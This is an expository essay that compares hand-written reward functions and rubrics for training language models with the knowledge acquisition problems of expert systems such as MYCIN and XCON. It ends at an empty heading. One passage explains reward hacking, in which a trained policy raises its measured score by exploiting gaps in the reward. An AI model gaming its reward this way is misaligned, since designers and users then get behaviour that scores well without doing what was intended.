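# Hand-Specified Rewards and the Knowledge Acquisition Problem of Expert Systems

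## Expert systems, reward functions and the comparison between them

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying rules its builders obtained from human specialists. Such programs dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s. They diagnosed infections, interpreted chemical measurements and checked computer orders for missing parts. Many were slow to build and expensive to keep correct. Many were also brittle, meaning they failed badly and without warning on cases their builders had not foreseen. Researchers traced much of this to the step of making specialists' knowledge explicit and keeping it correct, which they called the knowledge acquisition problem or bottleneck.

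Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its behaviour and changing the program to raise the score. Designers do not have to write down how the program should behave, only what earns the score. Where no automatic check exists, they have gone back to writing down specialist knowledge, either as weighted measurements or as checklists for grading answers. This knowledge is now in the test the program trains against instead of the program itself, which raises the question of whether the difficulties expert systems had in acquiring knowledge remain.

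### Rules and the specialists behind them

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, pointed out that an ordinary payroll program also contains expertise, in accounting and tax. But its programmers have built that knowledge into one fixed procedure, so someone would have to recode the program to make it advise an employee on the effect of two more deductions. An expert system keeps its knowledge in a rule base, separate from the inference engine, the program that applies the rules. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The inference engine contains no knowledge of the subject; it takes the facts of a case and works out what follows from the rules. A knowledge engineer interviews the specialists and turns what they say into rules.

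*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) uses as an opening example PUFF, an expert system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a San Francisco medical center. All its knowledge about lungs was in 55 rules. One rule was roughly that if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild diffusion defect, and total lung capacity is 110% of the predicted value or more, and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale up to 1) of emphysema. The inference program worked backwards from a possible diagnosis, looking for rules that would establish it and checking whether their conditions held in the patient's data or followed from other rules. PUFF's engineers took this program from MYCIN, an earlier system for infectious diseases, and left out the rules about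 infections. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, describes how such an inference program was later sold as an expert system "shell" for customers to fill with rules.

Edward Feigenbaum, who led this work at Stanford, thought the reuse of old inference programs was no accident. On his view a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from the specialist knowledge in it, and only secondarily from the generality of its inference method. "In the knowledge is the power", as he put it. Human experts seemed to him to bear this out, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist too. So did DENDRAL, his group's program for working out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. On one problem, DENDRAL's knowledge of a single instrument left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. The group added data from a second instrument and a simple theory for reading it, and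 one candidate remained, the right one. (The second instrument brought new measurements as well as new rules, so the credit does not all belong to expertise.)

By the mid-1970s Feigenbaum's group had concluded that "the acquisition of domain knowledge was the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. This was partly because much of what an expert relies on is good guesses and good practice that no textbook records, and the expert cannot simply recite it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Another person can draw this knowledge out, but only by taking the expert through many specific cases. PUFF's engineers used a hundred. They turned what they learned into rules, ran the rules on further cases, and showed the results to the physiologist, who was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far.

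PUFF nonetheless took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 fresh cases, it agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counts a match. Small systems in narrow fields often succeeded. Shadbolt quotes the computer scientist Alan Bundy, who was surprised in 1987 at how many commercial problems could be solved with fewer than a hundred rules on a desktop computer. However, four of the six large early systems that Shadbolt lists never got past the prototype stage. Tom Gruber worked on the problem as a doctoral student in the 1980s. In *Knowledge Acquisition*, an account on his website, he gives the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous, though he adds that plain database tables were far easier to build and maintain.

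Feigenbaum's remark about the bottleneck was an explanation of why his group built META-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemistry from measured data, within a rule format and constraints that people had set. In some tests, META-DENDRAL recreated rules the group had earlier drawn from its experts, and for one family of molecules it found rules that chemists had not yet worked out. Using a hybrid design to address the bottleneck, with people specifying some parts and data supplying the others, is therefore about as old an idea as the complaint itself.

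### Policies, rewards and rubrics

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation. For a robot, the action might be an arm movement. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. In each round of training, the policy acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers, a second language model scored them, and the algorithm shifted the first model towards the higher-scoring answers.

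A reward function can be tiny. The first example in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, a guide to software for building training environments, gives 1 to a message between five and twenty characters long and 0 to any other. In mathematics a reward can compare the final answer with the known one. For most writing, advice or medical reasoning no such check exists, and one common substitute is a reward model: a neural network that learns from preferences. People, or another AI system, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. The network gives each answer a number, and in the usual set-up its training fits those numbers to the choices through

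$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that the wider the gap between the two numbers, the surer the prediction. Nobody has to say why A is better. In exchange, as Gunjal and colleagues note, reward models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to latch on to superficial things such as length and formatting.

The alternative is to say why. A designer picks some measurable properties of the situation or the answer, called features, and gives each one a weight:

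$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Here each $f$ is the value of a feature and each $w$ is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. A driving reward might add points for progress along the road and subtract many more for a collision. When a reward is written by hand, a person chooses all the features and weights, and each choice is a claim about what matters.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or task, and as a reward it is the same formula with two changes. Each $f$ becomes a yes-or-no judgement $c$, worth 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights:

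$$R = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

The grader, also called a "judge" or "verifier", is a language model that makes the judgements. With positive weights, the division puts every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not outweigh a prompt with seven. The division does not change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. With a single criterion of weight 1, the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong check used in mathematics.

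Suppose a parent asks how to treat a baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria. The rubric uses the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains correctly how the dose depends on body weight | 0.7 | no | yes |
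| Uses plain words | 0.3 | yes | yes |

The weights add up to 2.0. Answer A earns 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 and scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Answer B earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 and scores 0.50. Training would favour A.

Adding up points is common but not universal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates the answer's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which did better than the weighted sum. They judged that the weighted sum offers more control but "can be brittle".

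### The comparison as Millidge and Patel made it

In an August 2025 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge attributed part of the recent progress in AI to billions of dollars spent on PhDs, doctors and other specialists. These experts write questions and supply example answers and reasoning, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge called this, "in a way", "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", but noted that experts now give many examples of their thinking instead of programming it as code. Developers then train a model to imitate the examples, a method known as behavioural cloning. Millidge took the need for so much effort as a sign that the models still lacked some core ability to learn, and moved towards a later date for human-level AI.

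The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quoted Millidge's passage in an argument about how soon human-level AI will arrive. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, the practice is pointless, and if they will not, human-level AI is not close. This argument does not depend on the history of expert systems, since the video version of the essay cuts the passage off before it mentions them, without changing the reasoning.

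This claim is broader than one about reward design, and partly different, since behavioural cloning uses no reward function. A doctor who writes a model answer avoids much of the trouble Feigenbaum described, because only a rubric requires the doctor to explain what makes an answer good. In this respect, hand-written rewards are closer to the old rule bases than the practice Millidge had in mind is, but neither writer offers evidence on whether such rewards fail as the rule bases did. Patel comes nearest with a story about a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. At a dinner with the biologist, an AI researcher said this would be easy to train for. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a separate training pipeline for each such task isn't worthwhile.

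*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of automated science, argues that language models can overcome the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by translating the scientific literature into formal statements, which logical reasoners and databases then check. This is plausible for published knowledge, although the review concedes that extraction from papers remains imperfect. Translation removes the labour of converting text into rules, but it is less clear how it would help with knowledge that experts have not written down. The same review reports that experts often could not articulate the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and no textbook contained PUFF's 55 rules.

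### Four difficulties to test for

The term "bottleneck" covers several separate problems, and a reward design might have one but not another. Four of them recur in the expert-system literature: elicitation, coverage, interaction and upkeep.

Feigenbaum stressed the problem of elicitation, which is that experts cannot state what they know. The problem is worse when the knowledge is spread over several people. Bobrow and colleagues describe a Xerox project on paper transports for copiers in which some engineers produced plausible designs but could not analyse whether they would work, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. Shadbolt reports that by 1989 many in the field had stopped thinking of the job as extracting facts from an expert's head and spoke of building a model of the expert's knowledge. They had also found that experts can criticise a working system more easily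 than they can specify one in advance. Rubric researchers are now acting on much the same observation. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) presents a method that infers an expert's criteria from the expert's comments on pieces of work, and treats the first version of the rubric as a hypothesis to correct. Many rubrics may also be needed, because each may serve only one prompt. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports that so many groups try to generate rubrics automatically because writing one for every query takes substantial expert effort.

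Coverage fails when a case arises that the rules do not provide for. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness on problems "not foreseen by its builders" as one of the two major limits on large software, along with the labour of building it. Such failures are hard to notice because, as Bobrow and colleagues observed, a rule base often contains no statement of its own limits. MYCIN had rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes a symptom, so it could not mark a case as strange. A rubric has the same weakness. An answer to the fever question that met all three criteria but also recommended aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, would score a perfect 1.

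When rules or criteria interact, changing one affects others. Early enthusiasts saw the apparent independence of rules as a great advantage, but Feigenbaum already warned that writing knowledge as rules cannot make it modular if the subject itself is not. The team behind R1, a system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because of how they interacted with earlier ones. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, wrote that rules were hard to understand and modify because nobody had properly specified their function. In a weighted sum, the criteria interact because each one's share of the score depends on the total weight. Suppose the fever rubric gains a fourth criterion, "asks how old the baby is", with weight 1.0, and only answer B meets it. Answer A falls from 0.65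 to 0.43 and B rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The advice on urgent care now decides a third of the score instead of half, although its weight is unchanged.

Both expert systems and hand-specified rewards need upkeep as knowledge changes. Around 1967, new knowledge was accumulating so fast in DENDRAL that the program was at risk of becoming too rigid to change, and Feigenbaum's group turned to rules because they seemed easier to modify. They were easier only up to a point. R1, later known as XCON, consisted of rules from the start, yet Wright (1993) names the effort of keeping them current, consistent and valid as its most serious drawback. Upkeep of a reward also involves retraining. A corrected rule in an expert system applies to the next case, but when a medical guideline changes and someone corrects the rubric, the trained policy behaves as before until someone retrains it.

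That delay follows from the main difference between the two kinds of system. An expert system only applies its rules, whereas training pushes a policy to score well on them. A gap in PUFF's rules did harm when a patient's case happened to fall into it, but training in effect searches for gaps. It tries many behaviours and strengthens whichever score highest, including any that score well for reasons the designer never intended. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the designer wanted. A trained policy can come to routinely exploit a gap that an expert system's users would have met only occasionally.

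## MYCIN: rules and confidence numbers taken from physicians

MYCIN, an expert system built by a group at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Treatment often has to begin before a laboratory can identify the organism, so the program worked from partial evidence such as the patient's age, recent surgery and the first look at a sample under the microscope. The specialists who supplied its rules therefore also supplied numbers for how strongly a rule supported its conclusions. About 440 of the roughly 500 rules in the later version had such numbers, which worked much like the weights in a rubric and caused problems of their own.

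### Building and correcting the rules

Edward Shortliffe, whose thesis described the system, was its first knowledge engineer and got the early rules by talking with physicians. A typical rule was roughly that if the organism came from the blood, is rod-shaped, does not hold a standard stain, grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is *Bacteroides*. In the 1974 version, the user typed the conditions in near-English and rated the certainty of the conclusion from 1 to 10 when prompted. The program then printed the rule back in its own wording for the user to approve.

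*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the group's own account of the project, describes the cycle that followed. The specialist told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases, often in an overnight batch, to check whether any advice had become worse. If it had, the two discussed the case and changed the rules again. If not, the specialist tried new cases until one went wrong. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had raised no problems.

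The group considered the slowness of this loop one of the key problems in building an expert system. A faster loop would still have missed any gap that no test case involved. When the group counted how often each rule applied, it found that some rules had never succeeded on any case. A few of these contained mistakes. Others covered rare circumstances, and the group kept them because they held much of the expertise.

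The group was also wrong in its early assumptions that specialists could write a new rule without looking at the existing ones and without knowing how the program would use it. Some specialists wanted to see similar rules first, mainly to judge how strong the new one should be. Sometimes they also had to understand how the rule would affect the whole solution.

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, so that a physician could trace and amend faulty rules without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session in which MYCIN has wrongly named *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause of an infection. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible and prompts the physician to say whether it is correct. The physician answers that the rule is correct but its first condition should have been false. That condition is that the organism's general category is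 unknown, and this organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. TEIRESIAS then finds the two rules that might have established the category and shows which condition stopped each one. The physician replies that both rules are right and neither should have applied here. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the physician for one that would identify the category in this patient.

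Correcting a specific error is much easier for an expert than answering a request like "tell us about blood infections". Davis argued that TEIRESIAS, which asked for such corrections, could help an expert state a rule that nobody had put into words. The session is weak evidence for this, because Davis had created the error by deleting an existing rule. It shows that TEIRESIAS could locate a gap when someone already knew the missing rule. The method also assumed that MYCIN's way of reasoning was sound and only its rules were at fault.

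The collaborating specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, although much of it went into EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without its medical rules. Looking back, the group found that it had built tools for knowledge engineers more readily than for experts. It had underestimated how much intellectual effort it took to build a good rule base and how much an expert needed to know about the rest of the system.

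### Certainty factors

MYCIN's physicians rarely spoke in certainties. They would say that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan turned such phrases into certainty factors, numbers running from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules both supported a conclusion, the program combined their factors:

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2(1 - CF_1)$$

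The second rule closes part of the gap that the first has left between itself and certainty. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, quotes two rules for patients with bacterial meningitis whose organism the laboratory has not yet identified. One gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 if the patient is taking corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system. The other gives it 0.2 if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. For a patient who meets both descriptions, the result is

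$$0.4 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.52$$

The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1. It approaches 1 quickly, since ten rules at 0.3 each give 0.97. The program treated a conclusion with a total of 0.2 or less as not known.

Certainty factors were attractive because a physician had to supply only one number for each link between evidence and conclusion, but it was less clear what that number measured. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the group's account, acknowledges that most factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. The rule that suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* carried extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could also mean either that a link was weak or that the rule's author was only 20% sure the link existed.

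Victor Yu, the physician who developed the meningitis rules, often had trouble choosing the numbers. In e-mails from early 1976, the group argued over Yu's use of factors such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for weak clues, which would matter only when several of them together passed 0.2. Jan Aikins, another member, doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without upsetting this arrangement, and expected specialists elsewhere to disagree with the numbers. Yu thought such disagreement useful, since precise numbers gave outsiders something to criticise. (OpenAI's rule-based rewards, decades later, fit the weights to data instead.)

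William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody can weigh a fact without knowing its context, and made up three rules about carrying an umbrella as an example. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain counts 0.1 towards rain, heavy cloud counts another 0.1, and summer counts −0.9. With all three present, the formula then in use gave −0.71, strong evidence against rain. Clancey's own judgement was +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, when neither is expected.

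The combining formula does not allow for this because it assumes that each piece of evidence bears on the conclusion independently. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the scheme amounted to ordinary probability theory plus an assumption of independence. This assumption restricts the numbers an expert can consistently give. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding supports it at 0.7. A second, independent finding can then support the disease at no more than about 0.04, because anything higher would push the disease's probability above 1. An expert who gave both findings 0.7 would contradict the theory without noticing.

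Adams also showed that certainty factors could rank diseases wrongly, because they measure how much evidence changes a belief, not how strong the resulting belief is. Evidence that raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% has a certainty factor of 0.5. Evidence that raises the probability of another from 20% to 80% has a factor of 0.75, even though the first disease is still more likely.

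Adams's strong version of the assumption required findings to be independent across the whole population. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, redefined the factors, but the new definition still required findings to be independent of one another among patients with the disease and among patients without it. The network of rules also had to form a tree, so lines of reasoning could not split and later rejoin. Heckerman judged that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

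The two *E. coli* rules above illustrate the worry. Steroids and alcoholism both matter at least partly because they weaken the body's defences. Once the physician knows from one of them that the patient's defences are weak, the other should probably add less than the formula allows. A weighted rubric has the same problem when two criteria overlap, because an answer can earn points twice for one merit.

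*Expressiveness rule based expert systems*, a later critique of the model, argues that uncertainty itself makes separate rules harder to maintain. A fact that guarantees a conclusion does so whatever else is known, but when a fact only makes a conclusion more likely, its effect depends on what else is known. Attaching a number to each rule therefore doesn't preserve the independence that rules without numbers can have. Shortliffe came to share much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommended belief networks, which use probability theory and record explicitly which facts depend on which.

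None of this seems to have harmed MYCIN's advice much. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment didn't change in any case. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, probably because a single drug covers many organisms. Adams suggested that MYCIN also avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple.

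The experts' numbers could be rough because small errors in them usually did not change the final decision. A trained policy is not protected in the same way, since training responds to differences in the score itself.

### The blind evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid the source of the advice from the judges. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous kinds. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, ranging from a medical student to faculty specialists, prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, which made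 ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated every prescription. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by a majority, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
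|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, who received 50. Ten cases are too few to show which of the two was better, but they are strong evidence that the program prescribed about as well as the specialists and far better than the student. The treatment patients actually received covered every treatable organism, as MYCIN's did, but often used more drugs than necessary.

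Evaluators accepted little more than half of what the Stanford faculty prescribed, so on hard cases there was no agreed expert answer for a rule base to encode. In each of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win approval from a majority of evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of them preferred a combination of drugs.

MYCIN never entered routine use, though poor advice is an unlikely reason given these results. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. Physicians also needed patience to use it, because they had to type in the facts of the case. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, question 39 was still about risk factors.

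### What the rules left out

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach with MYCIN's rules, and the attempt showed how much the rules left out. They had seemed a natural choice for teaching because they came from experts and MYCIN could display them to explain its conclusions.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what every word of the rule meant but not why it was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could give sound advice in ordinary cases without this reason, but a student needs it, and so does anyone deciding when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, stained teeth may be an acceptable harm. A rubric that penalised all use of tetracycline in young children would penalise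 a physician who prescribed it for this reason.

The experts could not always fill such gaps. When Clancey and colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing conscious steps. Later builders of expert systems went further, claiming that experts justify their judgements rather than recall how they reached them.

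Other knowledge was contained only in the order of a rule's conditions. Order doesn't affect the meaning of "A and B" in logic, but it mattered in MYCIN because the program tried to settle each condition, by applying other rules or questioning the user, before moving to the next. The rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, which kept the program from asking whether a small child drank. This order relied on an assumption about society that the rule did not state.

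The same rule began with three other conditions: that the infection was meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence was available, and that the meningitis was bacterial. Clancey observed that if some 40 rules begin with the same three conditions, there is probably some structure behind them. Here the structure was a strategy of working from the general to the particular. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered which bacterium to treat. Nobody had written this strategy down explicitly. The order of the rules also determined which questions came first, but it reflected only when someone had entered them. A student watching the program could not tell whether it asked questions in a particular order because of a physician's strategy or because of when the rules were entered.

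This made the rules difficult to change as well as to teach. To build a successor called NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy separate from medical facts, Clancey's group needed many hours with the original rule writers to work out what the rules were for. One rule listed five ranges of protein level in the spinal fluid, each with its own set of certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infection. It was based on the expert's simple idea that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests one of the others. A physician new to MYCIN would have needed that explanation before changing the numbers. The meanings of terms also shifted as rules were added. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample, which did not harm the program's advice but made the rules vaguer.

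Because MYCIN's rules omitted the reasons behind them, the system also handled fewer cases. Meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus people normally encountered in California's San Joaquin Valley, once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the fungus there. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of infections in patients who never visited the valley, but MYCIN could not.

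Clancey wanted builders to record strategies and reasons explicitly, but he recognized that this would turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", which might take considerable help and patience. Physicians also do not normally diagnose by reasoning step by step from causes, so a program that always did so could be slower at ordinary cases. The plain, uniform rules had let the group build and test MYCIN quickly, at a time when little was known about how to make such a system.

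By 1993 Clancey had become more doubtful that better notation could solve the problem, and now regarded the drift of terms as an inherent part of changing a knowledge base. Spelling out exactly when general advice applies could backfire, because the program would need more information and might no longer use the advice where it would have helped. With hindsight, Clancey would have started by giving MYCIN to the medical students, challenging them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and to explain why.

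## XCON: a rule base of which half changed every year

XCON, an expert system that checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, got the kind of trial in daily work that Clancey later wanted for MYCIN. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the program and called it R1. During 1980, factory staff who thought it had made a mistake began sending in report forms, and Digital set up a permanent team to correct the rules. Digital had to keep the rules current for years, and the work grew with the program. Nobody had to do this for MYCIN, which never reached routine use.

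### Configuring a computer by rule

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780, the model McDermott started with, had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. This work slowed production, and Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program to do it. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott blamed these failures on the amount of knowledge the task required.

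R1 kept its knowledge in a database and a set of rules. The database described each of the 420 components then available for the VAX-11/780 by about eight properties. The rules stated how components could go together. One rule applied, roughly, when the program was placing modules in a box, the next module was an interface for several terminals, that module had no panel space yet, and a suitable backplane (the board that modules plug into) had enough free slots. The program then checked the panel space.

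The program that applied the rules worked in cycles. In each cycle it compared all the rules with a description of the partly configured computer, chose one whose conditions held, and carried it out. This changed the description, so different rules might apply in the next cycle. When two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, the program carried out the special case first. McDermott (1980) reported in *R1* that an average order took 1,056 cycles, and that on average three different rules could follow any given rule. R1 seldom had to undo a step, because its rules' conditions usually contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable next step.

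### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott learned the basics from two manuals and from Dick Caruso, a Digital engineer who had divided the task into smaller ones. After three person-months, R1 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

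Most of this knowledge emerged as Feigenbaum had described. Experts objected to something in a configuration and, while explaining the objection, often mentioned related matters that nobody had asked about. They were poor judges of whether they had supplied everything relevant. For two parts of the task they swore that they had, so McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and rules later replaced the procedures.

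In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and R1 configured the orders correctly after the corrections. People at Digital expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. Between May and December 1980, however, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders.

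These reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, mistakes in the data people had typed in, and complaints from people who had misunderstood the output. By that division, wrong or missing rules account for reports on roughly 16% of orders. McDermott concluded that R1 had still been very inexperienced when it passed its test, because its 50 orders were a tiny fraction of those possible. MYCIN's developers had also stopped when new cases no longer caused trouble, but MYCIN was never used on enough patients afterwards to show how much such a test could miss.

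R1 could not easily detect that it was missing a rule. It treated a part of the task as finished when none of the rules for that part applied any longer. Early versions had about 100 more rules for checking whether the goal had been reached, but McDermott removed them because they had turned out to be unnecessary. This was reasonable if the remaining rules were complete, but if they were not, R1 had no general way to distinguish a finished job from one that had stopped because a rule was missing.

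XCON became reliable, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's course page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Both this page and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Feigenbaum said maintenance cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of people who had built the expert-system industry. On these figures, XCON would have paid for its upkeep even if the savings were several times smaller than estimated.

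That upkeep required a department, whose first team had 12 members: a manager, three people collecting data on components, five maintaining the rules, and three working out how to fit the program into Digital's other work. The five maintainers each took about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, a Digital employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that the team could take over maintenance only after about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon. Most of the team were engineers with no special knowledge of AI. Digital later trained such staff with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

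### Why changes became harder

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It also reported that the program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Half of 6,200 is about 3,100 rules a year, more than the 2,500 in the whole program when Polit described it around 1984. Feigenbaum's $2.7 million divided by 3,100 is roughly $870 per changed rule, although the money presumably also paid for keeping the component data correct.

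Some of these changes were unavoidable because Digital kept changing its products and wanted XCON to handle more of them. McDermott had started with the VAX-11/780 partly by luck, and later thought that Digital might never have adopted R1 if he had started with the older PDP-11 line. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on combining them were less specific, so configuring it took more rules.

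The task also grew. One of the main reasons for building R1 was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that it did this. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and for these the staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. R1 therefore had to configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without. The factory next asked for configurations tailored to particular customers. R1 would also need to produce floor plans that fitted the customer's room, because it was planned for use in sales offices.

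During the second half of 1980, these additions and others took R1 from about 500 rules to 850. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed, and the other 250 gave the program new abilities. Better interviews with the experts in 1979 could hardly have produced those 250 rules, because Digital had not yet decided that it wanted the new abilities. A reward designer faces the same kind of change whenever users want something new from a model, even if the original criteria were complete and correct.

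McDermott thought these additions supported the common claim that a rule-based program can grow piece by piece. Both the second configuration and the customers' special requirements had required almost no change to the existing rules. But a rewrite earlier in 1980 had already provided evidence against the claim. McDermott's group had rewritten R1 in an improved version of its rule language, which took four person-months and reduced 750 rules to 500. About 150 rules disappeared because the group found duplicates, more general rules or simpler methods. McDermott concluded that knowledge added bit by bit was likely to become convoluted and hard for a human maintainer to follow, and that more than one such rewrite would probably be necessary.

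As the rule base grew, the effects of a change became harder to predict. A rule's effect depended on which rules had fired before it, because they had produced the situation in which it applied. Suppose one rule assigns any disk drive to a free controller, and a maintainer adds a more specific rule that gives a new type of drive two controllers. The new rule fires first and leaves no controller free for an ordinary drive later in the same order. Both rules may describe the hardware correctly, but the old rule now has a different effect even though the maintainer hasn't changed it. To avoid this, the maintainer has to know what other rules are likely to have done before a rule fires.

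The criteria in an ordinary rubric do not interact this way. The grader judges each one against the same finished answer, so a new criterion cannot use up something that another depends on. The new criterion can still change how much the others count, and training on the new total score can change which answers the policy gives.

### RIME

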